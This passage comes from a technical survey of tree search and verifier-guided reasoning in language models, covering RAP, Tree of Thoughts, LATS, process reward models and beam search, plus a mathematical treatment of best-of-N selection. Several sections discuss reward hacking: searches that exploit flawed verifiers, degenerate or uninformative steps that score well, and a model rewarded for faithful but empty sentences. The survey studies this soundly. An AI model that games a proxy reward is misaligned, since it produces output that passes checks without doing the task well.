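The pattern was different on the first 300 GSM8K questions. With answer agreement as the only reward, accuracy was 35.0% after one iteration and 44.7% after ten. Adding self-evaluation raised these figures to 41.0% and 45.0%. Adding action likelihood instead raised the first to 37.3% but lowered the second to 42.3%. Hao and colleagues suggest that likelihood is informative when steps are short and follow a fixed pattern, as in "pick up the red block", but that in free-form sentences it also depends on unimportant words. A reward can therefore improve the first answer but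 be a poor guide for further search, although some of these differences are too small to be conclusive with only 300 questions.

### The lead over GPT-4

The best-known claim for RAP is that it let LLaMA-33B beat GPT-4, then a far stronger model, by 33% in relative terms. This figure compares overall averages of 64% and 48%, or about 128 puzzles solved with RAP and 96 by GPT-4. About 29 of the 32 extra solutions came from the two-move and four-move puzzles. On the 114 six-move puzzles, the difference was about two solutions, and RAP did clearly worse than GPT-4 when it used ten iterations instead of twenty.

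RAP also had more help than GPT-4, which wrote a whole plan in one attempt and had to work out which moves the rules allowed. In RAP, a program listed the legal moves for each state, so the search could propose an illegal move only if a predicted state was wrong. The search also had a count of the goal conditions met. With at most five choices at each of six moves, there are no more than 15,625 sequences, and a conventional program with this information could try them all.

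Access to the legal moves doesn't account for the whole gain, because the search also had them when it ran without rewards, and it succeeded 2% of the time. Most of the guidance came from combining the probability the base model assigned to each move with the goal count. But the paper includes no test of the plain model with the legal moves, or of the search with exact states, so its results don't show how much the predicted states contributed.

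A larger test used Llama-2 70B on 602 puzzles of up to 12 moves. In the harder version, where the worked examples in the prompt could have any length, ten iterations of RAP solved 51% of the puzzles and chain of thought solved 5%. RAP solved 74% of the six-move puzzles but only 9% of the twelve-move puzzles. When the prompt used examples of the same length as the puzzle, which requires knowing the length of the solution in advance, RAP solved 32% of the twelve-move puzzles.

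In a follow-up, *LLM Reasoners*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024) described each of several methods as a choice of reward, world model and search algorithm. For chain of thought, the "world model" just appends the latest step to the list of steps. They found that predicting an explicit state helped most in physical settings like Blocksworld. They also checked 100 chains of thought on general-knowledge questions by hand and found errors in up to 39% of those with correct answers. Reward-guided search raised accuracy and made such cases less common, which is some evidence that it improved the reasoning as well as the final answers.

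### Tree of Thoughts: search without a predicted state

At about the same time, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed a similar search, *Tree of Thoughts* (ToT), without a separate world model. A state in ToT is the problem plus all the "thoughts" written so far, where a thought may be an equation, a crossword answer or a paragraph of planning. The base model proposes several next thoughts and rates the resulting partial solutions. The search can be breadth-first, keeping the best few partial solutions at each level, or depth-first, following the most promising branch until it ends or looks hopeless and then backing up to try another.

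One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed intermediate equations and rated each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search kept the best five results at each of three steps. ToT solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, while a single chain of thought solved 4%. Even perfect selection among 100 chains per game would have solved only 49%. ToT probably did better because it could immediately discard first equations that made the game unsolvable, a mistake that about 60% of the chains made.

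ToT and the 100 chains generated similar numbers of tokens per game, about 5,500 and 6,700 respectively, but Yao and colleagues list a higher price for ToT, $0.74 against $0.47.

The contrast with RAP is less sharp here than the definitions suggest. Each thought in the Game of 24 ends with the numbers still available, so the model writes down the new state as part of its step. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) defines the method as purely appending thoughts, but adds an outside validator that discards any thought inconsistent with the situation the earlier thoughts have created. The method therefore still needs some way to track that situation, even if the search has no component called a world model.

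Yao and colleagues also tested different models for proposing and rating steps. When GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, the success rate fell from 74% to 64%. When GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 rated, it was only 31%. In this game, the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the ratings.

Unlike reward hacking, the scoring error in the crossword experiment came from scores that were too low, which made the search drop good answers before developing them. ToT filled in 60% of the words correctly, against about 16% for chain of thought, and solved 4 of 20 small puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct word as impossible because it was rare or obsolete, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", and the search abandoned that branch. Without this pruning, the search found correct solutions to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed,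 but it returned only one of them because its rule for choosing a final answer was also poor.

### LATS: acting instead of predicting

A system that can try an action and observe the result has less need to predict that result. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applied MCTS to models that use tools and websites. The method, LATS, selects nodes with UCT, as RAP does, but sends each action to a real environment, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and stores the result. The model rates each node after seeing this feedback, and the node's value combines that rating with how often the model proposed the same action. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and LATS adds it to the prompt for later attempts.

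On HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, LATS with GPT-3.5 answered 63% of 100 questions, compared with 54% for a version of RAP with the same tools and 39% for ToT. However, the environment revealed whether each proposed answer was correct, and the search could make up to 50 attempts, so these percentages are closer to pass@N than to ordinary accuracy. All the search methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still informative. Without the model's own ratings, LATS dropped to 37%, so knowing whether a finished answer was correct did not replace guidance during the search.

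The programming tests are better evidence about proxy rewards. For each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the model wrote a few tests of its own. The search generated up to 40 programs, used the share of these tests passed as its reward, and submitted the highest-scoring program to the benchmark's real tests. With GPT-3.5, LATS passed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 63.1% for RAP and 68.1% for Reflexion, which revises a single attempt using feedback. Maximising the model's own tests therefore improved the programs by an independent standard. With GPT-4, LATS led Reflexion by only 92.7% to 91.0%, a difference of about three exercises.

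In WebShop, a simulated online shop, products bought using LATS had 75.9% of the requested features on average, compared with 59.1% when choosing the best of 30 separate attempts. Purchases that met the whole request rose only from 32% to 38%, or three more out of 50.

LATS also has to return to earlier states, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. This is easy in a simulated shop or in text, where a program can restore an old prompt, but it may be impossible after a real purchase or a sent email. A world model lets the system simulate such actions without carrying them out, though the simulation may be wrong.

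### Reducing the cost of the tree

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that classical planning research could often ignore the resources that thinking requires, but a language-model planner uses tokens, time and tool calls to think. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* that RAP and ToT waste computation by searching a full tree even for easy questions and by exploring several branches that mean the same thing. When the model proposed four sub-questions for a GSM8K problem, on average only 2.3 differed in meaning at the first level of the tree and 1.8 at the fourth.

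Their method, SEAG, first samples ten chains of thought. If the answers mostly agree, it returns the majority answer and stops. Otherwise it starts a tree search in which a small language model groups proposals that imply each other. The search expands one proposal from each group C and selects groups by

Q(s, C) + w · π(C | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, C) + 1),

where π(C | s) is the total probability the base model gives to the proposals in the group. An idea that the model phrases in three ways thus gets one branch with a larger bonus, where RAP would give it three branches. The search ends early once the paths leading to one answer have collected enough reward.

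Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 400 GSM8K questions with Llama3-8B:

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 76.2% | 1 |
| Majority vote over ten chains | 84.5% | 10 |
| ToT | 78.5% | 105 |
| RAP | 82.5% | 128 |
| SEAG | 86.0% | 42 |

RAP used almost 13 times as many calls as the majority vote and was two points less accurate. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) reports a similar result with a model of the same family and size. RAP used 18,600 tokens per question to reach 86.2% accuracy, while a vote over 32 chains used 5,200 and reached 87.3%. RAP's small advantage over voting with LLaMA-33B did not carry over to these newer models. However, Lee and colleagues found that RAP and their own search were more accurate than voting when the ten sampled answers disagreed widely, which is the reason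 for deciding question by question whether to use tree search.

*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) borrows a pruning rule from classical planning. The rule defines a state's novelty as the size of the smallest combination of facts that is true in it and was not true in any earlier state. A planner discards states when this size is too large, because only large combinations of their facts are new. In an exact analysis of the Game of 24, the rule could discard 88% of the states in a game, which had about 3,700 on average. Instead of calculating novelty exactly, Hamm and Ajanovic ask the model whether a new state is novel compared with those already in the tree, and they prune the state if the model answers "no". This method can be used without a formal list of facts, but a mistaken "no" can remove the path to the solution, as mistaken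 ratings did in the crosswords.

Planners can also reduce language-model calls by using a separate world model. *GATS* (2026) describes a planner whose layered world model consults a language model only in unfamiliar situations. The planner solved all 100 tasks in a synthetic test without calling a language model during planning, while LATS solved 92% with about 37 calls per task. This result shows how efficient search is when the world model already covers the domain, but provides little evidence about domains it doesn't cover.

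Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, made the same change to RAP itself. Their version, CATS, uses a conventional simulator for the states, which they describe as faster and more reliable than asking the model. The language model only rates how likely each move is, using phrases such as "Very Likely" that a program converts to numbers. CATS also assigns each Blocksworld move a cost and requires the plan to stay within a budget. When the budget equalled the cost of the cheapest possible plan, GPT-4.1 alone solved 2% of six-move puzzles, while CATS with GPT-4.1 solved 71%.

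Without a budget, the order changed on long puzzles:

| Moves needed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 75% | 38% | 40% | 34% | 39% | 36% |
| CATS with GPT-4.1 | 97% | 96% | 76% | 44% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 100% | 97% | 84% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

On ten- and twelve-move puzzles, GPT-4.1 did better without the search than with it. The simulator computes states exactly, so errors in predicted states can't be the cause. Zhang and Liu attribute the decline to the preference for low-cost plans, and the plans CATS found were close to the lowest possible cost. Weak ratings of early moves or too few iterations could also have caused it, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 95% of the twelve-move puzzles with no external search, although its plans cost roughly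 15% more than necessary.

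## Searching step by step with a trained verifier

RAP and Tree of Thoughts relied mainly on the base model's own judgement of its steps. A trained verifier instead learns to judge steps from labelled examples. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual design, which has the same structure as a reward model but outputs a score r between 0 and 1 for the problem and the solution so far. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, and training reduces

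loss = −[ y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r) ].

If 30% of partial solutions of a certain kind have the label 1, the loss is smallest at r = 0.3. The score therefore estimates the probability that such a solution has the label 1, and its meaning depends on what the labels record.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A label can record either whether a step is correct or whether the partial solution is likely to end in the right answer. In an invented example, a problem asks for the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. The base model solves it half the time from scratch.

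| Next step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "The two sides add up to 10." | Yes | 80% |
| "Twice the perimeter is 40." | Yes | 50% |
| "The two sides add up to 20." | No | 15% |

A verifier that checks correctness gives the first two steps the same score, although "Twice the perimeter is 40" doesn't help solve the problem. A verifier that estimates the chance of success scores the useful step higher, but it also gives the false step some credit, because the model sometimes corrects the mistake later. Unlike correctness, the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution.

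Some definitions combine the two questions. *AutoPRM* (2024) used an earlier definition by Uesato and colleagues, which counts a step as a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if the model can no longer reach the right answer without revising that step. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the common practice of using rollout success as a proxy for correctness.

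Usefulness is also harder to label. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a verifier for models that look things up before answering, compared its automatic labels with those of a frontier model. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labels marked whether a step added anything new and useful.

Ignoring usefulness can lead to reward hacking. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for every sentence faithful to a source text and learned to write correct sentences that added no information. One remedy is to score progress. Process Advantage Verifiers do this, according to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). If progress is the change in the chance of success, the three steps in the table score +30, 0 and −35 points.

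### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained a PRM on about 800,000 human step labels. The labels covered 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

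The neutral label proved necessary. In an early phase, the labellers built solutions by choosing among proposed steps, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that, in the paper's words, "made frustratingly slow progress towards a solution". The final PRM still counted neutral steps as correct, so its score measures correctness rather than progress.

Lightman and colleagues mostly labelled solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because each contained an error the PRM had missed. In small-scale tests, this choice made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

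The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when it chose among 1,860 samples for each. Given the same samples, it beat both a majority vote and an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether the final answer is right. Its lead widened as the number of samples grew. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the vote 61.3%.

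The PRM and the ORM were trained on different sets of solutions, so that comparison is imperfect. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical solutions with either step labels or outcome labels, and the models trained on step labels still performed better. However, those step labels came from the large PRM rather than from people.

The PRM also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a solution that put the chance of the bags ending up the same at 1/6. The right answer is 1/3, because after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she moved.

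### Labels from rollouts and final answers

Human labels are expensive, and labels for one model's solutions may not cover the mistakes another model makes. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a PRM on the OpenAI labels and applied it to solutions by Google's PaLM 2. They found that even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4.

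In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with rollouts. From each step of a solution, a model called the completer finishes the problem eight times, and a program compares the results with the answer key. The step can then be given a soft label, which is the share of completions that are right, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their verifier on hard labels because these fit the standard software for training language models.

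If the true chance of success after a step is p, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. For the three steps about the rectangle, that probability is more than 99.9%, 99.6% and 73%. So hard labels barely separate the useful step from the useless one, and they usually mark the false step as good. But on a very difficult problem, a correct step that leaves a 5% chance of success gets the label 0 about two times in three.

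Soft labels keep these differences but are noisy. With 16 rollouts, the number Snell and colleagues used for their verifier, an estimate of a true 50% chance has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Rollout labels also depend on the completer, which in *Math-Shepherd* was a 7-billion-parameter model, even for verifiers that later judged solutions from models of up to 70 billion parameters.

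The method still produced a useful verifier. Given 256 samples from LLaMA2-70B for each of 500 MATH problems, the verifier picked a correct answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. With DeepSeek-67B the figures were closer, at 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%. All three methods used the same samples, but the majority vote did not need a verifier with 34 billion parameters.

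Labelling one ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that OmegaPRM reduces this number by using a binary search to find the first error. It runs rollouts from the middle of the solution, then searches the later half if any succeed and the earlier half if none do. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of sixteen. This works only if rollouts rarely succeed after an error, so the search will go wrong if the completer repairs mistakes. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this kind of bias among the problems with rollout labels and gives consensus filtering as a proposed remedy. *R-PRM* (2025) describes consensus filtering as combining rollouts with a language-model judge's verdict, which reduces the noise.

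An outcome-supervised value model (OVM) needs no rollouts from intermediate steps. It is trained on whole sampled solutions, with every prefix labelled by whether the solution's final answer is correct. If 30% of the solutions that share a prefix end correctly, a score of 0.3 minimises the loss for that prefix, and this is the prefix's value. Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Lightman and colleagues also trained their ORM with the same label at every token of a solution, but they used only its score at the end.

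### Verifiers that write out their checks

Some verifiers give their score as text. The simplest, such as RAP's self-evaluation, use the probability of the word "Yes." *R-PRM* and *VRPRM* (2025) have the verifier reason in words before it gives a verdict, so it can redo a calculation before judging it. *VRPRM*, which covers problems with images, needed only about 5,500 labelled steps with written reasoning and 40,000 examples without it.

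Written checks add a lot of computation to a search. If a search scores 16 candidates in each of ten rounds and each check takes 200 tokens, the verifier generates 32,000 tokens, often far more than the solutions contain.

A formal proof checker can label steps without people or rollouts. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematics, and labels the step incorrect if Lean rejects it. The labels don't depend on any model's ability to finish the proof, but a faulty translation can make them wrong. In one published example, Lean rejected a mathematically sound step only because the translation gave a library theorem in the wrong form.

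*LeanPRM* uses a different standard of correctness from ProcessBench, a standard test of finding errors in solutions. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. During training, the number of steps the verifier flagged too early by the ProcessBench standard rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its gap on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

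### Beam search over steps

Beam search is the simplest way to search with a verifier that can score partial solutions. The base model writes K candidates for the first step, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b. The model then writes K/b continuations of each kept candidate, which gives K candidates again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. With K = 16 and b = 4, each kept candidate gets four continuations.

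Beam search can greatly outperform best-of-N. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time, provided the earlier steps were right. A complete sample is then correct with probability 1/32, and pass@16 is 40%. Beam search with K = 16 generates the same number of steps as 16 complete samples, 80. With a perfect verifier, it fails only if all 16 candidates are wrong in some round, so it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Best-of-N can't exceed pass@N because it chooses among independent samples, but beam search can because it continues only the partial solutions that are still correct.

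An imperfect verifier can reverse this. Consider K = 4 and b = 2, with these four openings:

| Opening | Verifier's score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a familiar formula | 0.80 | 0% |
| Guess a pattern from small cases | 0.75 | 0% |
| Rewrite the problem in new variables | 0.60 | 90% |
| Restate the question | 0.40 | 0% |

The search drops the only good opening after one round. Every later candidate extends one of the two hopeless openings, so the search would fail even if the verifier were perfect at later steps. Best-of-4 with the same four openings would complete all of them, including the third, which a verifier might recognise as good much more easily once it is finished. A larger b helps, but it leaves fewer continuations for each surviving candidate.

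Such losses can accumulate. If there is only one good path, and it has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, its chance of surviving ten cuts is about 35%. Many real problems have several good paths, so the search can still succeed after losing one.

Lookahead search is meant to reduce these errors by continuing each candidate for a few more steps before scoring it, which takes extra computation. Monte Carlo tree search can also return to a branch it has explored little, while beam search never returns to a candidate it has dropped.

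### Combining the scores

A finished solution has one score for every step, and choosing among solutions requires a single number. The three common choices are the last score, the lowest score and the product of all the scores. They can lead to three different winners:

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Ten steps, each 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.60 |
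| Q | Three steps, each 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.73** |
| R | 0.99, 0.30, 0.97, 0.98 | **0.98** | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines its solution score this way. If each score instead estimates the chance of a right final answer, the last score already accounts for all the earlier steps, and multiplying the scores would count early uncertainty repeatedly. For example, a solution to a hard problem might score 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 after successive steps. The product, 0.23, would make the solution look poor despite its final score of 1.0.

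The experiments roughly fit this distinction. Lightman and colleagues, whose labels recorded correctness, got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems out of 500. They note that the product slightly favours solutions with fewer steps. Snell and colleagues, who trained their verifier on soft rollout labels, found that the last score worked best. They attribute the difference from earlier work to the type of label. Their PRM beat an ORM even when they used only the PRM's last score, so the step labels apparently helped the verifier learn better features.

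Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) builds the product into training. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), it models the first invalid state in a solution and uses the chain rule of probability to connect the step rewards to the outcome. If h_t is the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were valid, then

P(no step goes wrong) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − h_T).

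Each step's score then means the same thing across solutions, which matters when a search compares them. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which introduced CRM, reports that the method consistently beat strong baselines in best-of-N, beam search and reinforcement learning, and resisted reward hacking. One limitation of the formula is that the product can never rise, so a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it cannot regain its earlier score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* argues that verifiers should allow more flexible transitions between reasoning states.

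### Spending a fixed budget

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), an early demonstration of search with an OVM, found that the search generally beat ranking complete answers with an ORM when both used the same number of sampled paths. The gap narrowed as the number of paths grew, and with Mistral-7B and 100 paths on GSM8K, the search no longer had an advantage.

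Snell and colleagues compared the methods more systematically, using 500 MATH problems and budgets of up to 256 generations. They counted beam search with N candidates per round as N complete samples, and they counted lookahead search's extra steps toward its budget. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank at larger ones, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget. Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others had only one or two steps, which suggests that the search was exploiting the verifier.

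The result depended on how difficult the problems were. Snell and colleagues sorted them into five groups by how often the base model solved them. In the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N in the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress in the hardest group. They suggest that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies the verifier's flaws. On harder problems, they suggest, the base model rarely finds the answer without guidance.

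Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 generations by choosing the best method for each difficulty group separately. This is the source of the paper's well-known claim of a fourfold reduction in compute. But sorting the problems by difficulty required 2,048 samples per problem, which the comparison leaves out. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a model could learn to predict difficulty directly. The fourfold figure therefore measures the benefit of choosing the method well when each problem's difficulty is already known.

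They also compared search with a model about 14 times as large that wrote a single answer. For equal total compute, including pretraining, the small model can multiply its computation per question by

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where M is the ratio of the model sizes and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number in pretraining. With M = 14, the factor is about 258 when R is 0.16 but only 16 when R is 22. The small model therefore did best when it had relatively few questions to answer. On easy and medium problems it could beat the large model, but on the hardest ones the large model was usually the better investment.

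These experiments used a model from the PaLM 2 family, which dates from 2023 and solved far fewer MATH problems than current models do. Later studies also found that no method is best everywhere. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends on the base model and the PRM as well as on difficulty. With a strategy chosen on that basis, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models on four datasets and found that no strategy was best in every case.

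### Larger trees and several models

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, built a system called STILL-1 in an attempt to reproduce the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1. Its reward model learned only from final answers. To score a partial solution, the system completes it several times and averages the reward model's "Yes" probabilities for the finished texts, so the reward model never has to judge a fragment. The base model and the reward model both came from Llama-3.1-8B. On 500 questions from each of four mathematics tests, the results were:

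| Test | One answer | Best-of-100 | STILL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 58.3% | 69.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 38.5% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.2% | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| College Math | 39.0% | 43.0% | 44.8% |

The gains over best-of-100 amount to 9 to 20 questions per test, and it is unclear whether they came from the search. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many solutions the search sampled. In a related experiment, each expansion created three nodes with five completions each, and at that rate seven expansions would exceed 100 completions. STILL-1 also had a calculator to check the arithmetic and added a bonus for answers that many completions shared.

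Replacing the reward model made a bigger difference than adding the search. On MATH, best-of-20 scored 62.4% with a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B and 71.2% with one based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The second score is slightly higher than the whole search system achieved with the Llama-based reward model.

Jiang and colleagues also scored unfinished solutions without completing them. Beam search that kept five of ten candidates reached 64.0%, no better than the 64.8% they report for best-of-10 in another experiment. They found that the reward model had trouble distinguishing early steps, which mostly restate the problem. STILL-1 therefore expands every node in the first layers before it starts to select among them. When Jiang and colleagues compared three search algorithms, all of which completed solutions before scoring them, beam search did worst and a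 version of tree search that could return to any unfinished branch did best.

*Ensembling Large Language Models with Process Reward-Guided Tree Search* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LE-MCTS, a tree search in which a randomly chosen language model writes each new step, so one solution can combine steps from several models. The *Math-Shepherd* verifier scores each step. As in RAP, the search selects branches with UCT and judges each by its best continuation, so one overrated step can lead to more searching along its branch.

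Using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, LE-MCTS averaged 73.8% over five mathematics datasets. Choosing the best complete answer from several models with the same verifier averaged 69.9%, and beam search over several models' steps averaged 66.1%. The comparison with complete answers is more informative because it separates the effect of tree search from the benefit of having several models. LE-MCTS's lead was largest on the harder datasets, at 9 points on MATH and 6 on a set of graduate-admission questions. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, it was half a point behind.

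Part of the average comes from tuning, because the reported scores use the best of three exploration settings for each dataset. Any single setting would have averaged about 73.0%. The search ran for up to 200 iterations, adding one step each time, so it wrote about as much text as 20 ten-step solutions. Park and colleagues don't report how many tokens each method used, so it is unclear how much of the remaining three-point lead comes from using the same compute better.

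## What theory predicts when an imperfect reward is maximised

A reward model can be right on average and still overrate the answer it scores highest. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all the base model's answers are equally good. The highest-scoring answer is then the one with the largest error. The expected error is zero for one random answer, but +1.0 for the highest-scoring of 4 answers, +1.8 for the highest of 16 and +2.3 for the highest of 64. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-N.

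The winner's curse alone doesn't make search harmful. If true reward varies independently of the proxy's errors and with the same spread, each contributes half of the winner's proxy reward on average. With 16 samples, the winner's proxy reward averages 2.5 and its true reward 1.25. With 64 samples, the averages are 3.3 and 1.7. The proxy overstates the winner's true reward, but searching more samples still finds better answers. The true reward falls only if there is another problem, such as errors that cluster among the highest scores.

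### Best-of-N on a percentile scale

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so each score can be replaced by its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. If ties are negligible, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample. All N samples fall below u with probability u^N, and differentiating this gives the density of the winner's percentile:

N · u^(N−1).

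Its mean is N/(N+1), which is 0.80 for four samples and 0.91 for ten.

The density also gives the KL divergence from the base model. A single sample has density 1, so the divergence is the average of log(N · u^(N−1)) over winners, or log N + (N−1) · E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/N, and therefore

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

The divergence is 1.4 with ten samples and 5.9 with a thousand. Ties make it smaller. In the earlier example with two openings, it can't exceed 1.14 with a perfect pass-or-fail check, however many samples are drawn.

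Now suppose that the true reward equals the percentile up to 0.9 and is zero above that. The reward model ranks nine tenths of the answers perfectly but puts a worthless tenth at the top. The expected true reward is

∫₀^0.9 u · N u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1) · 0.9^(N+1).

| Samples | Mean proxy reward | Winners from the worthless tenth | Mean true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 0.405 | 0 |
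| 2 | 0.667 | 19% | 0.486 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 27% | **0.492** | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 41% | 0.443 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 65% | 0.285 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 0.968 | 96% | 0.037 | 2.43 |

The true reward peaks at three samples, and with ten it is lower than with one. If only the top 1% of answers are worthless, it peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten samples but falls to 0.36 with 100, below the 0.49 of a single sample. The best number of samples is roughly one over the square root of the worthless share, so repairing the reward model enough to remove three quarters of the worthless answers only doubles that number.

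### Does the curve turn only once?

Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem giving conditions under which the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. It applies to any selection method with a strength setting, such as N in best-of-N, that meets two requirements. First, when the strength is raised, the ratio of the new density to the old one must increase with the score, so that probability moves towards higher scores. Second, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the strength must also increase with the score. For best-of-N this derivative is 1/N + log u, which increases with u, so the second requirement is met. The true reward only has to be bounded and non-negative.

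That leaves four regimes: steady improvement, reward hacking (a rise and then a fall), "reward grokking" (a fall and then a rise) and immediate decline. According to a corollary, the regime depends on whether the true reward is rising or falling at the bottom and top of the proxy scale. For example, reward hacking occurs if it rises at the bottom and falls at the top.

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", claims more than this. Steady improvement is one of the four regimes, so a decline isn't inevitable.

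The claim of a single turn is also too strong as printed. Let the true reward be 1 for answers with percentiles between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 0.95, and 0 for all others. This reward is bounded and non-negative. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.3^N + 0.95^N − 0.6^N:

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.650 | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.689 |

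The curve falls, rises and falls again. The proof goes wrong because it applies a classical result about the average of a fixed function to a function that changes with N. For best-of-N, the conclusion still holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is the case when only the top tenth is worthless. But the corollary misclassifies that case as steady improvement, because the true reward rises at the bottom of the scale and is flat at the top.

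How many times the curve changes direction matters to anyone who chooses N by experiment. If the curve has a single peak, they can stop adding samples once accuracy starts to drop. In the case above, stopping after the drop at two samples would miss the best result, at five.

### Softer selection rules

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, so drawing more samples always makes the selection stronger. Soft best-of-N adds a second setting, λ, to control selection strength separately. It draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the answer's proxy reward. When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If λ stays fixed while N grows, the output distribution approaches the KL-penalised solution with β = 1/λ, so extra samples improve the approximation without making the selection ever more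 extreme.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with a single setting, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. On the percentile scale, the winner's density is

(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1)),

which is close to the exponential shape of the KL-penalised solution. For the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the lowest possible. The method needs μ + 1 complete answers on average.

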